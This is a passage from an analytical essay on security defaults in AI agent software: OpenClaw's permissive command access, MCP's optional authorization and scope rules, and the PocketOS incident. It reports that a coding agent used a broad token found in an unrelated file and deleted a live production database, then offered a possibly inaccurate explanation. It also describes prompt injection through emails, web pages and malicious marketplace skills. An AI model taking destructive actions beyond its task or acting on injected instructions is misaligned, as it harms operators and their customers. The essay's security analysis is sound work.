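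*Safer Than YOLO* then introduced a compromise called "auto", which owners can turn on. Commands on the owner's approved list run immediately. A language model reviews any other command, along with details such as the folder it would run in, and can allow a low-risk command once. If the review is inconclusive or unavailable, the agent prompts the owner. OpenClaw kept the existing default but promised to consider making "auto" the default for more users if it proved useful.

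Its reason was that protection shouldn't take away the operator's choice. This isn't a strong objection to a safer default, because owners could still choose full access with a single setting. A different default would change which owners have to act, and it would mostly affect those who had never thought about the question.

OpenClaw's advice has also moved away from its default. In May 2026, OpenClaw told owners to "start with the smallest access that still works" and widen it later, but shipped an agent with unrestricted shell access. By late November, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended "auto" for coding agents, and the reviewer could approve medium-risk commands as well as low-risk ones. But according to *Security trust model*, which covers features from the August release, commands still run without prompts by default.

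That release, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, let people choose read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session, and reserved full access for administrators. But existing sessions without a chosen mode kept their old permissions, and new ones inherited the general command policy unless someone picked a mode, so the new controls don't protect an owner who ignores them.

Some changes made OpenClaw stricter, but at least one made it more permissive. Its *Release notes* warn that after one upgrade, agents with the relevant tools can read and search other agents' conversations on the same gateway, including those of other users, unless someone has narrowed the setting. This is consistent with the idea of a single trusted operator, but it is a bad surprise for a household or small company that shared a gateway and relied on the old behaviour.

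### What OpenClaw restricts by default

OpenClaw is much stricter about who can give the agent instructions. On most messaging apps, an unknown sender gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the sender. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security* specifies that codes expire after an hour and that each app can have at most three pending requests. Groups also need the owner's approval, and the agent usually responds in them only when someone mentions it by name.

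Whether OpenClaw's gateway is open to the network by default depends on how someone installed it. In May 2026, OpenClaw described the gateway as local first, meaning that it accepted connections from the same computer. According to OpenClaw's newer *Security* document, a regular installation still accepts only local connections, but the container images (ready-made packages for running OpenClaw in a container) also listen for connections from other computers by default.

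A reachable gateway may still be protected. OpenClaw also documents that the gateway won't accept connections from other computers unless authentication works. An internet scan that counts every gateway that responds would include some that reject unauthenticated users and miss any that are reachable only from inside an office network. These counts are hard to compare unless they report whether the gateway required a password.

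Approving senders does little to prevent prompt injection, because the dangerous text can be in a web page or email that the owner asks the agent to read. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge this and list the settings that would help, including the sandbox. They also supply a ready-made configuration that blocks shell commands and file tools, which they say takes 60 seconds to apply. So they have already done most of the technical work for a restrictive default. The remaining drawback is that the assistant could no longer run shell commands or use file tools by default.

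The default also affects what OpenClaw counts as a security flaw. Its maintainers normally close a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is a sensible way to sort reports for a project that receives hundreds, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection. But an owner who keeps the defaults has no sandbox and no approval step for commands. An injected instruction can therefore make the agent run a harmful command without getting past any such barrier, and the maintainers would normally close a report of it.

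### The 470 security advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories (reports of security flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit that ended in mid-February produced the first 73. Another 150 arrived by the end of the month, while the maintainers were still fixing the first batch, and 247 more followed by mid-April.

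| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Links to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. It connects all the other parts, so an attacker who controls it can reach them. A recurring error in the links to messaging apps was that OpenClaw identified approved senders by details people could change, such as a name. Fifteen apps each had their own code for this check, so the maintainers had to get it right separately for each one.

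The command rules failed for a different reason. They relied on a command's text to predict what it would do, but the same action can be written in many ways. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that fixing these flaws one by one won't be enough, because each part of OpenClaw decides separately whom to trust. In one case, an attacker could combine three flaws, none rated critical in the reports, to run commands without logging in.

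Nearly all of the 470 advisories concern restrictions that didn't work, so their number is a poor measure of how dangerous the permissive default is. A flaw in the command rules matters to an owner who has turned those rules on, but an attacker gains very little by getting around them if the owner already lets the agent run anything. The count mostly leaves out harm from the default itself, partly because OpenClaw doesn't accept the default as a flaw.

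The total also depends on how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. Few projects attract so much attention so quickly, and a less popular framework may have only ten advisories because fewer researchers examined it. Counting methods also differ. Li and colleagues report that public trackers listed just over 100 advisories by April 2026, and that companies using other counting rules reached higher totals. None of these figures measures how many owners suffered an attack.

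ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, provides better evidence of actual abuse. Skills are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities, and Li and colleagues note that the project didn't require anyone to review them before publication. The company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, and later reports raised the number to 1,184. Agents treat installed skills as trusted instructions, so an open marketplace and an unrestricted shell make each other more dangerous.

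In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined users' own reports. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a concrete security concern, along with 180 relevant GitHub issues. The problems were mostly familiar, such as poor access control and exposed data. One post described an installation with a gateway open to the network, a disabled sandbox and passwords stored as plain text.

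The 162 posts are less than 1% of the total, which might suggest that users don't care much about security. The true share could be higher, because two language models filtered the posts first and may have missed some. The researchers checked 200 of the rejected posts and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 1.5%, which would mean more than 300 missed posts. Even then, only about 2% of posts would be about security. Akhond and colleagues still extracted 543 security suggestions from the comments, including narrower permissions, isolation and human approval.

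### Incentives in a free project

In the simple model, a vendor chooses by weighing liability against lost revenue. OpenClaw is a free project, so it earns nothing from an extra user and is unlikely to pay for that user's losses. The model as it stands therefore can't be used to predict OpenClaw's choice.

Popularity can benefit the people behind a free project. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, a few weeks after OpenClaw became famous, and the project had grown from one contributor to more than 1,800 by late April. If restrictions had made the assistant less impressive in its first week, its creator might have lost some of that benefit. This is plausible, but no one can observe how the project would have done with a stricter default.

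A simpler explanation is that Steinberger built the tool for himself. An experienced developer who wants to text commands to his own Mac doesn't need protection from his own settings, so full access is a good default for a program with one expert user. The tool then reached people who had never opened a command line. On this view, the default stayed the same as the audience changed, and nobody weighed lost users against liability.

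Ignorance of the risks is a weaker explanation for the command default. The maintainers describe the danger of prompt injection in detail, and version 2026.8.1 alone lists more than a hundred fixes to approvals and permissions. Yet they kept the default through all three waves of advisories. If they had kept it mainly because they were unsure of the risks, they would probably have changed it during those months.

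Volunteer labour doesn't explain the broad defaults well either. Unpaid maintainers may lack the time to find every bug, and according to OpenClaw's security policy, the best way to help is to contribute code. But choosing a default takes far less work than securing fifteen messaging apps. The main burden of a stricter default would come afterwards, from users asking why their assistant had stopped working.

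Other makers of this kind of agent have chosen different defaults. ZeroClaw runs low-risk actions, asks before medium-risk ones and blocks high-risk ones unless the user changes the setting. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* documents a version of OpenClaw's settings in which the agent can't run any command on the host until the user lists the permitted ones.

Paid agent products are not always cautious. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes IBM's 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products. Both had been through stricter review than a typical open-source project, yet both had similar weaknesses. The first product was an assistant that fixed bugs on GitHub. Its developers treated a user's request for a review as consent to everything the agent did next, even though a stranger could hide instructions where the user wouldn't see them.

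The second product, a platform for designing agents, placed few limits on the code those agents could run because its makers expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into service. LangChain makes much the same assumption about developers. Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are in commercial software, but they do show that a company with paying customers can make the same choices as a volunteer.

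### NemoClaw and the demand for restrictions

If many people wanted a more restricted OpenClaw, someone could profit from supplying one. NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with a policy for file and network access. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the agent can reach a list of approved services from the start. When it tries to contact any other service, the sandbox blocks the request and asks the operator whether to allow it. An approval lasts for the session, and a permanent change requires editing the policy file.

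The user chooses among three levels during setup. "Restricted" gives minimal access. "Balanced", the default, adds a search service and several sites where developers download software. "Open" adds workplace and messaging services such as Slack and Outlook. NVIDIA lists Telegram both as allowed by default and as added by "Open", so it isn't clear which level a Telegram user needs.

This design should cause less approval fatigue, because an agent contacts new services far less often than it runs commands, and each prompt is about something unusual. One gap is that GitHub is on the approved list, so an agent with a broad GitHub token could still publish private data there without triggering a prompt.

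NVIDIA considered NemoClaw, a restricted version of OpenClaw, worth building. This would be stronger evidence of demand if NVIDIA's business depended on selling the restrictions. But NVIDIA benefits when people run more AI of any kind, so it could gain from making OpenClaw acceptable to cautious companies even if NemoClaw earned nothing.

Other developers have noticed the same opportunity. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 projects derived from OpenClaw and found that they mostly changed security, how agents run and where people install them. None of the eight frameworks they compared offered both installation on the user's own machine and security suitable for a large company. However, a count of projects only measures what developers chose to build, and many open-source projects have hardly any users.

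OpenClaw's maintainers seem to expect demand to differ between customers. They recommend "auto" for businesses but leave full access as the default for everyone. Security economics would predict this difference, since a company with a security team understands the risk better than a person trying out an assistant at home and has more to lose. The maintainers could test how large the difference is by publishing the share of individual owners who try "auto" and then switch back.

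## The Model Context Protocol: a standard in which authorization is optional

LangChain and the maintainers of OpenClaw each choose defaults for their own software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, so its rules apply to software that many other people build. Those rules allow a server on the public internet to let anyone use its tools without logging in.

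Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to build on the protocol, four times as many as at the start of the year. The growth is clear, although the figure isn't a count of developers, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

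The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. A server offers tools, such as one that searches a company's customer records. A client inside the host manages the connection to each server. It retrieves the server's list of tools, forwards the model's tool calls and returns the results. A company can therefore write one server for its service that works with every host that supports MCP.

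Some servers run on the user's own machine. The host starts the server as a separate program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the channels an operating system gives every program. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that a local server runs under the user's identity and that attackers elsewhere on the network can't reach it. A login between host and server would add little protection, because a program that can start the server already has the user's access.

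A remote server accepts requests over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, and anyone who finds its address can send one. It therefore needs authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which determines what they may do. A server without these checks makes sense only if its owner wants anyone to be able to use it, as a contributor to the specification argued in den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*.

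Authorization protects a server from unauthorized access, but it doesn't protect the user from a malicious server or stop prompt injection. In an interview on the Latent Space podcast, MCP's creators acknowledged that they had no complete answer to which servers users should trust.

### Authorization from 2024 to 2026

| Revision | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization; each client and server could agree on its own method |
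| March 2025 | A common method using OAuth, with automatic registration of clients |
| June 2025 | Separate login services issue tokens, and each token works with one server |
| November 2025 | A rule for choosing scopes, and a new way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Stricter checks on who issued a login response; automatic registration on its way out |

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core specification, though its maintainers were considering how to add them. In *Authentication*, an early GitHub discussion thread, one participant called authentication for local servers "essentially a solved problem", because the user could build the credentials into the server. Remote servers were harder, and someone apparently from the project's team replied that they had thought about it, but "definitely not enough to bake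 something into the spec yet".

The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The user logs in on a web page and approves the request, and the application receives a token. Developers normally register their application with each service beforehand. The revision recommended that applications register themselves automatically, partly because manual registration "would create friction for users".

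According to den.dev, this first version made developers write parts of the OAuth login process from scratch, although most weren't security experts. The protocol's June 2025 revision let a server rely on a separate login service, called the authorization server. It also required servers to reject tokens that weren't issued for them, so a malicious server can't take a token it receives and use it elsewhere.

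New rules take time to reach users. In January 2026, the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than the revision released two months earlier, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the additions of July 2026. When a login response names its issuer, clients must check that the issuer is the one they expected, and they may not reuse credentials with a different authorization server. The maintainers also deprecated automatic registration, which they can remove after at least twelve months. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes these changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, not a new approach.

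### What "optional" means

The final July 2026 text, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, still contains the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", as has every revision since March 2025. The rules that follow it apply only to software that supports authorization, and they depend on the type of connection:

- Over HTTP, software should follow MCP's OAuth rules. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason.
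- Over stdio, software should not follow them. It should take credentials from its environment, which usually means a token that the user has pasted into a settings file.
- Over any other kind of connection, software must follow established security practice for that connection.

Developers who support OAuth must meet many strict requirements, such as validating every token, but a server without authorization is exempt from all of them and still complies with the standard.

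For a local server, the user decides how much access to grant when creating the token. If a developer supplies a GitHub token with the broad "repo" scope, MCP's rules on scopes do not apply.

There is a good case for leaving some remote servers open. A museum that publishes its opening hours through MCP gains nothing from a login page. But the rule that makes authorization optional applies equally to a company that forgot to protect its customer records. Padilla recommends that SDKs require OAuth for HTTP connections by default, and that the specification make developers switch authentication off explicitly. The museum could then keep its server open by changing one setting, and the company would learn that it had to choose whether to require authentication.

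### When a client requests every scope

Suppose a server gives access to a company's shared files and has separate scopes for reading, writing and deleting. A user asks an agent to summarise a report, which requires only reading. The client contacts the server without a token, and the server refuses the request. The refusal should list the scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope in "scopes_supported", a list the server publishes.

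| What the server provides | What the client requests | Result for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal that names "read" | Read | Least privilege |
| No scope in the refusal; a list with only "read" | Read | Least privilege |
| No scope in the refusal; a list with all three | Read, write and delete | Broad access |
| No scope in the refusal and no list | No particular scope | The authorization server decides |

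The rule yields least privilege if the server's developer either names the right scope or keeps the list short. MCP's maintainers intend the list to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, with clients requesting more later. But a developer could easily take the name "scopes supported" to mean every scope the server supports. A client that only needed to read a file would then also request permission to delete files.

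When the Model Context Protocol gained this rule in November 2025, its maintainers explained that a general-purpose client usually doesn't know enough about a service to choose among its scopes. They said that requesting all of them reduces friction and lets the user and the authorization server decide at login. They were right about the client, but the user may not know what each scope covers either, and sees the request when approving it is the quickest way to get started. The July 2026 text keeps the rule but no longer includes this explanation beside it.

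A stricter fallback is possible because MCP already has a way to add permissions later. If a token lacks a scope, the server can refuse the action and name the missing scope, and the client can send the user back to approve it. A client with no information about which scopes it needs could start with the smallest one available and request more when an action is refused. This would interrupt users more often, which the maintainers want to avoid. They advise servers to request everything an operation needs at once.

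Permissions also accumulate. Under the July 2026 rules, a client that needs an additional scope should request it along with every scope it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that needed to delete one file in the morning will therefore request delete permission again when it needs another scope in the afternoon. The new text is stricter in one respect than the old, which allowed servers to add related scopes that "commonly work together".

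Whatever the rule, it can't narrow access to a service that offers only one all-powerful token.

### How many servers are open

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured how remote servers use these options. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one that wasn't a real MCP server.

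| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The 29% in the middle row controlled access with API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, but without OAuth's login and consent steps. Authorization has always been optional in the standard, so the 40.55% may still comply with it. If OAuth had been mandatory for remote servers since March 2025, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, most of the servers in the table would be in breach.

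Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% is not an estimate of how many servers put someone's data at risk. One server in the sample did, because a company that had meant to use it internally forgot to add authentication. This exposed more than 5,000 records containing the names, phone numbers and addresses of customers, who had no say in how the company set up its server.

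The sample has other limits. Search engines miss servers behind firewalls and some commercial hosting services. The researchers also counted network addresses, so one deployment can appear several times. When they examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates. The count also gives a rarely visited demonstration the same weight as a heavily used server.

All 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test fully had at least one security flaw, and 114 let anyone automatically register an application with any return address. An attacker could register a fake application, send a victim a login link, and receive the code that gives access to the victim's account. The researchers selected these servers because they supported automatic registration, so the result doesn't extend to every OAuth server. Still, MCP had recommended this feature to make setup easier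 for users.

### Why a second audit found 91.8%

In July 2026, Padilla scanned for servers four times, drawing on eleven sources, and confirmed 640. Of the 414 that went through a full audit, 380, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. This looks far worse than 40.55%, but the two percentages measure different things, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key. The closest comparison is:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
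|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No authentication at all | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

The 22.8% figure comes from one of the four scans, in which 106 of 464 servers ran tools for anyone who asked. Padilla nevertheless calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated" at one point. Many of the fixed tokens in Padilla's vulnerability reports were empty or easy to guess, but servers with reported vulnerabilities are probably less secure than average.

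The audit's method also inflated the share of servers without OAuth. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange without credentials, and left out those that responded with an authentication error. Under MCP's rules, a server starts the OAuth process by returning that error, so the audit excluded many of the servers most likely to use OAuth.

This exclusion should have raised the share of fully open servers too, yet Padilla found a lower one. The additional sources or the stricter test of whether a tool would run could explain the difference. The population also changes fast, with 193 of the 464 servers gone three days later. The two studies therefore can't show whether security improved between them.

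Padilla's most alarming finding is 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring authentication. Padilla identified them mainly from their names and descriptions, and one server can offer many tools, so the figure is not a count of exposed machines. Neither study recorded which scopes servers list, so the scope rule's practical effect remains unmeasured.

### Did the race for adoption delay security?

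Anderson argued that platforms neglect security while competing for developers, and a standard faces similar pressure. Host makers want a protocol with many servers, and server developers want one with many hosts. If MCP had required every remote server to support OAuth, some developers with a small tool to share would have given up or chosen something simpler.

The best evidence that this mattered comes from MCP's maintainers. Their *Design principles* endorses "practical tradeoffs in service of adoption and usability" and prefers a "good enough" design when a correct one would burden developers. The original reasons for automatic registration and the scope rule were also about friction. But the principles are general and don't mention authorization. *Design principles* also warns that removing something from a popular protocol is nearly impossible, which is a legitimate reason to leave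 out an unfinished login system.

MCP got an authorization method within five months of its release, long before it became dominant. Competition may even have sped this up, because companies won't connect private data to a protocol that can't protect it. Staff from Auth0, which sells login systems, joined the early discussion and offered to help. The race for adoption therefore explains why authorization stayed optional better than why it came late, since an optional feature satisfies cautious companies without driving away hobbyists.

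A rival explanation is that MCP began as a local tool. In MLOps Community's *What an Anthropic Engineer Thinks About MCP* (2026), David Soria Parra, one of MCP's creators, recalled that the original version ran entirely over standard input and output. The creators told Latent Space that the idea came partly from their frustration that Claude couldn't work with files on their machines. For that purpose, the operating system already provided most of the protection a login would have added.

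This explains the priorities of 2024 well, but not everything in the first release. Padilla writes that HTTP came later in the protocol's development. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), however, the March revision replaced an HTTP connection that the November 2024 version already had. The designers therefore supported network use before they added authorization.

MCP's local origins explain even less well why authorization stayed optional in the July 2026 revision, when remote servers were common and OAuth support had existed for 16 months. Fear of disruption doesn't explain it either. The same revision removed MCP's sessions and opening handshake, largely because companies such as Microsoft and Google found them hard to run at scale. Older servers could keep using older versions of the protocol, and they could have done the same if the revision had required a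 login. The maintainers may have wanted to keep allowing public servers, but requiring developers to declare a server public would have done that too.

MCP's records might settle the question. Maintainers cite their design principles when they accept or reject proposals, so a rejected proposal for mandatory authorization would show whether they worried about losing developers. Another test is whether protocols that were remote from the start also made authorization optional while competing for users. If they did, local origins can't be the main reason MCP's authorization is optional. The timing of future changes won't settle the question, since MCP's popularity and its remote use have grown together.

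The SDKs allow a more direct experiment. Soria Parra noted that because developers rely on them, the maintainers have influence they lacked a year earlier. They could release a version that refuses to start a remote server without authentication unless the developer marks it as public, then watch how many new servers appear. If the number hardly changed, requiring authentication would probably never have slowed adoption much.

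## The PocketOS deletion: one token with authority over everything

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. As far as anyone has reported, nobody had tricked the agent. It used a token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Stricter MCP rules wouldn't have helped, because the agent took the token from a file and sent its request straight to Railway.

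Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Crane blames Railway and Cursor, the coding agent PocketOS used. He had already contacted lawyers when he posted it, and he wrote little about PocketOS's own mistakes. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming the central facts and disputing a few others.

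### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

By Crane's account, PocketOS was running Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor has since become Grok Build. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, where Railway stores a service's data. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the job.

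The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the production data, the live records that customers relied on. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation of its own actions can be plausible and still be wrong. The model also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Read literally, that rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company.

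The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, though some reports give the wrong date. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. It also says restoring the business took 30 hours, whereas in Crane's post 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data.

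PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the database within days, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | An AI agent, with no product named |
| The token | Every Railway token can do everything | This one covered the whole account, but narrower ones existed |
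| The backups | Deleted along with the volume | Only looked unavailable; off-site copies also existed |
| The data | Three months missing, with no word on recovery | Fully recovered after Crane's post |

The token's original purpose and the harm to customers also rest on Crane's word, though Railway's reply doesn't contradict either.

### Where each layer was permissive

The token was probably harmless while people used it only for domains. Crane says PocketOS had no idea the token could delete data and that Railway gave no warning when issuing it. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed", but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

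It isn't clear that Railway offered a token limited to what PocketOS needed. Its tokens can cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be confined to one environment. These options limit where a token works but not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, even a token confined to production might have been able to delete the production volume. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but designed them for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. Crane is wrong that every token has full authority, but seems right that PocketOS couldn't simply create one for domains alone.

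Railway could have offered such a token with some engineering work and a longer menu. The personal blog Rentier Digital points out that Cloudflare, GitHub and Stripe give customers fine-grained control over token permissions for free, so the extra work is evidently manageable. An easier change would be to make the project token the default, which would add a few clicks for people who manage several projects.

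Crane also warned customers about Railway's new MCP server, saying it used the same authorization model. Abdelwahab describes a narrower model, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools, and a login page where the customer chooses which projects the agent can reach. That is an improvement, but Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" there is too strong. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, and an agent that finds a broad token on disk can bypass the MCP server.

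The API's second weakness was that it deleted volumes without confirmation or delay. Anyone who deleted the same volume from Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had come to rely on an API that carries out every authenticated request. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as one sent by text message, but nobody would be there to answer it when a script clears out test volumes overnight.

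Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API. This presumably means storing each deleted volume for two more days and inconveniencing customers who want their data erased immediately. The delay protects against a faulty script or a tired employee as well as an agent. Unlike an approval prompt, it also works when nobody is paying attention when the deletion happens, provided someone notices within two days.

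Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so one mistake could remove both the data and the means of restoring it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. Both accounts could be true, since the off-site copies may have saved the data. But PocketOS couldn't see those copies, so it couldn't restore from them, and it spent at least the first day with nothing newer than its three-month-old backup.

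Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. PocketOS could have protected itself earlier by copying the database to another provider every night, which would have required only some storage and a short script. One customer, replying to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, described adding a ready-made backup template after reading Crane's post.

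It is harder to know what would have kept the agent away from the token, because Crane doesn't say where the file was. If it was inside the project folder, a sandbox limited to that folder would still have let the agent read it. PocketOS could have kept the token in a password manager, though retrieving it would have taken a minute or so each time someone needed it. Cursor could have made its software ask before sending an outside service a credential the agent had found. That would interrupt developers whose agents need such credentials for legitimate work, and it might miss a token inside a script.

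Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying its guardrails "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy a production environment. The guardrails didn't stop the PocketOS deletion, and a customer could not have told from that sentence how often they would stop such an action.

### The case for blaming PocketOS

There is a good argument that PocketOS was mainly responsible. It left a long-lived token in a file that its agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. An independent backup would have protected it against data loss from any cause, including a failed disk, a malicious employee or the collapse of its hosting provider. PocketOS also knew far better than Railway or Cursor what the database was worth to its customers. Rentier Digital argues that such a token shouldn't have existed "regardless of who used it". Another reply in the forum thread said customers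 would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

This argument is convincing about backups but less so about the token, because customers can't be expected to guard a domain-management token like a master key if they don't know it is one. Every customer would also have to store the token carefully, while Railway needed to change its API only once. One legal principle places liability on whoever can best manage the risk. Under that principle, PocketOS should answer for the missing backup, and Railway for the token's scope and the instant deletion. It is harder to say who is responsible for the agent's access to the file without knowing how PocketOS had configured Cursor.

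Railway's customers have also changed. Abdelwahab writes that they used to be mostly engineers, but that many people now use the platform through an agent, and their experience varies much more. An API that executes every authenticated request immediately suits an engineer who has written and tested a script, but it is a poor default for someone who doesn't know their agent is calling it. OpenClaw, a tool built for one expert, had the same problem when it reached the general public.

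### Who bore the loss

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them. Crane expected the billing corrections alone to take weeks.

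Railway's recovery of the data presumably saved much of that later work, but it came too late for Saturday's customers. Crane doesn't give a total in dollars or say how many firms or renters were affected, so the division of the loss is only roughly known. The renters hadn't chosen PocketOS or any of its suppliers, and the rental firms that had chosen PocketOS couldn't have known about a token on one of its computers.

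PocketOS also lost working time and risked losing customers, so it had a strong reason to be careful. Yet it kept a dangerous token and had no recent independent backup. Ignorance of the risk therefore explains its part in the incident better than indifference to other people's losses does.

### What the contracts covered

Under the published contracts, the customer bears nearly all of a loss like this. Cursor's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, offer the product "as is" and exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. The same terms very probably applied in April, because ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, captured a version on 29 April that had taken effect in January, and it had recorded no change by September.

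Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (29 January 2026), customers are responsible for their own backups and should not store their data only on Railway. PocketOS is small and may have been on the ordinary plan instead, whose *Terms of Service* also limit warranties and cap damages. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cited here is from November 2026, so the April text may have differed.

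| Contract | Warranty | Liability cap | Other relevant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, standard | None | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Users bear all the risk of letting it run code automatically |
| Railway, enterprise | Only that Railway won't knowingly include malicious code | Twelve months' fees | No compensation for lost data; neither limit applies to gross negligence |
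| Anthropic, commercial | Almost none | Twelve months' fees | No compensation for lost data; the customer decides when a person should review outputs |

Anthropic's terms bind its direct customers. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic covering the incident.

Cursor's clause on automatic execution could matter a great deal in a dispute, but Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned that feature on. If it had, the clause puts the risk on PocketOS. If it hadn't, either someone at PocketOS approved the command or Cursor ran it despite the settings. PocketOS would have its best claim against Cursor if Cursor overrode the settings, which is plausible. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

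A cap also reduces the vendor's share of the loss as the loss grows, so it weakens the incentive to prevent accidents most for the worst ones. Suppose a company pays Cursor $40 a month, so that the cap is $240. If an agent causes $2,000 of damage, Cursor pays at most 12% of it. For $100,000 of damage, Cursor pays at most 0.24%, far below the 10% at which the vendor in the earlier model would restrict its default.

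The liability limits have a reasonable defence. A vendor that charges $40 a month can't tell whether its agent is working on a hobby website or a company's only copy of its accounts. If it had to cover every loss in full, it would have to charge the hobbyist for risks that only the company creates. The company knows what it has at stake and can buy insurance or keep backups. Cursor states that it wouldn't offer its service on these terms without the limits.

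That defence works best when customers understand the risk they are accepting, which Crane evidently didn't. Customers may not find better terms elsewhere, since Vercel, a rival host, sets the same cap as Cursor, according to ConductAtlas. The renters never agreed to any of these caps, and whether product liability law would cover a loss like theirs is a separate question.

Railway probably owed PocketOS very little under its contract, yet it changed its API within days. Uncertainty about the risk could explain the change. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", which suggests he didn't know what the API allowed, although Railway already delayed deletions on its website and so understood the danger of accidental deletion in general. Crane's post also drew wide attention, and any hosting company would want to fix a flaw that prospective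 customers were reading about. In the same response, Railway promised only to "take another look" at how customers choose a token's scope. Changing that process might have made its product slower to set up.

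## Claude Code: from approval prompts to automated review

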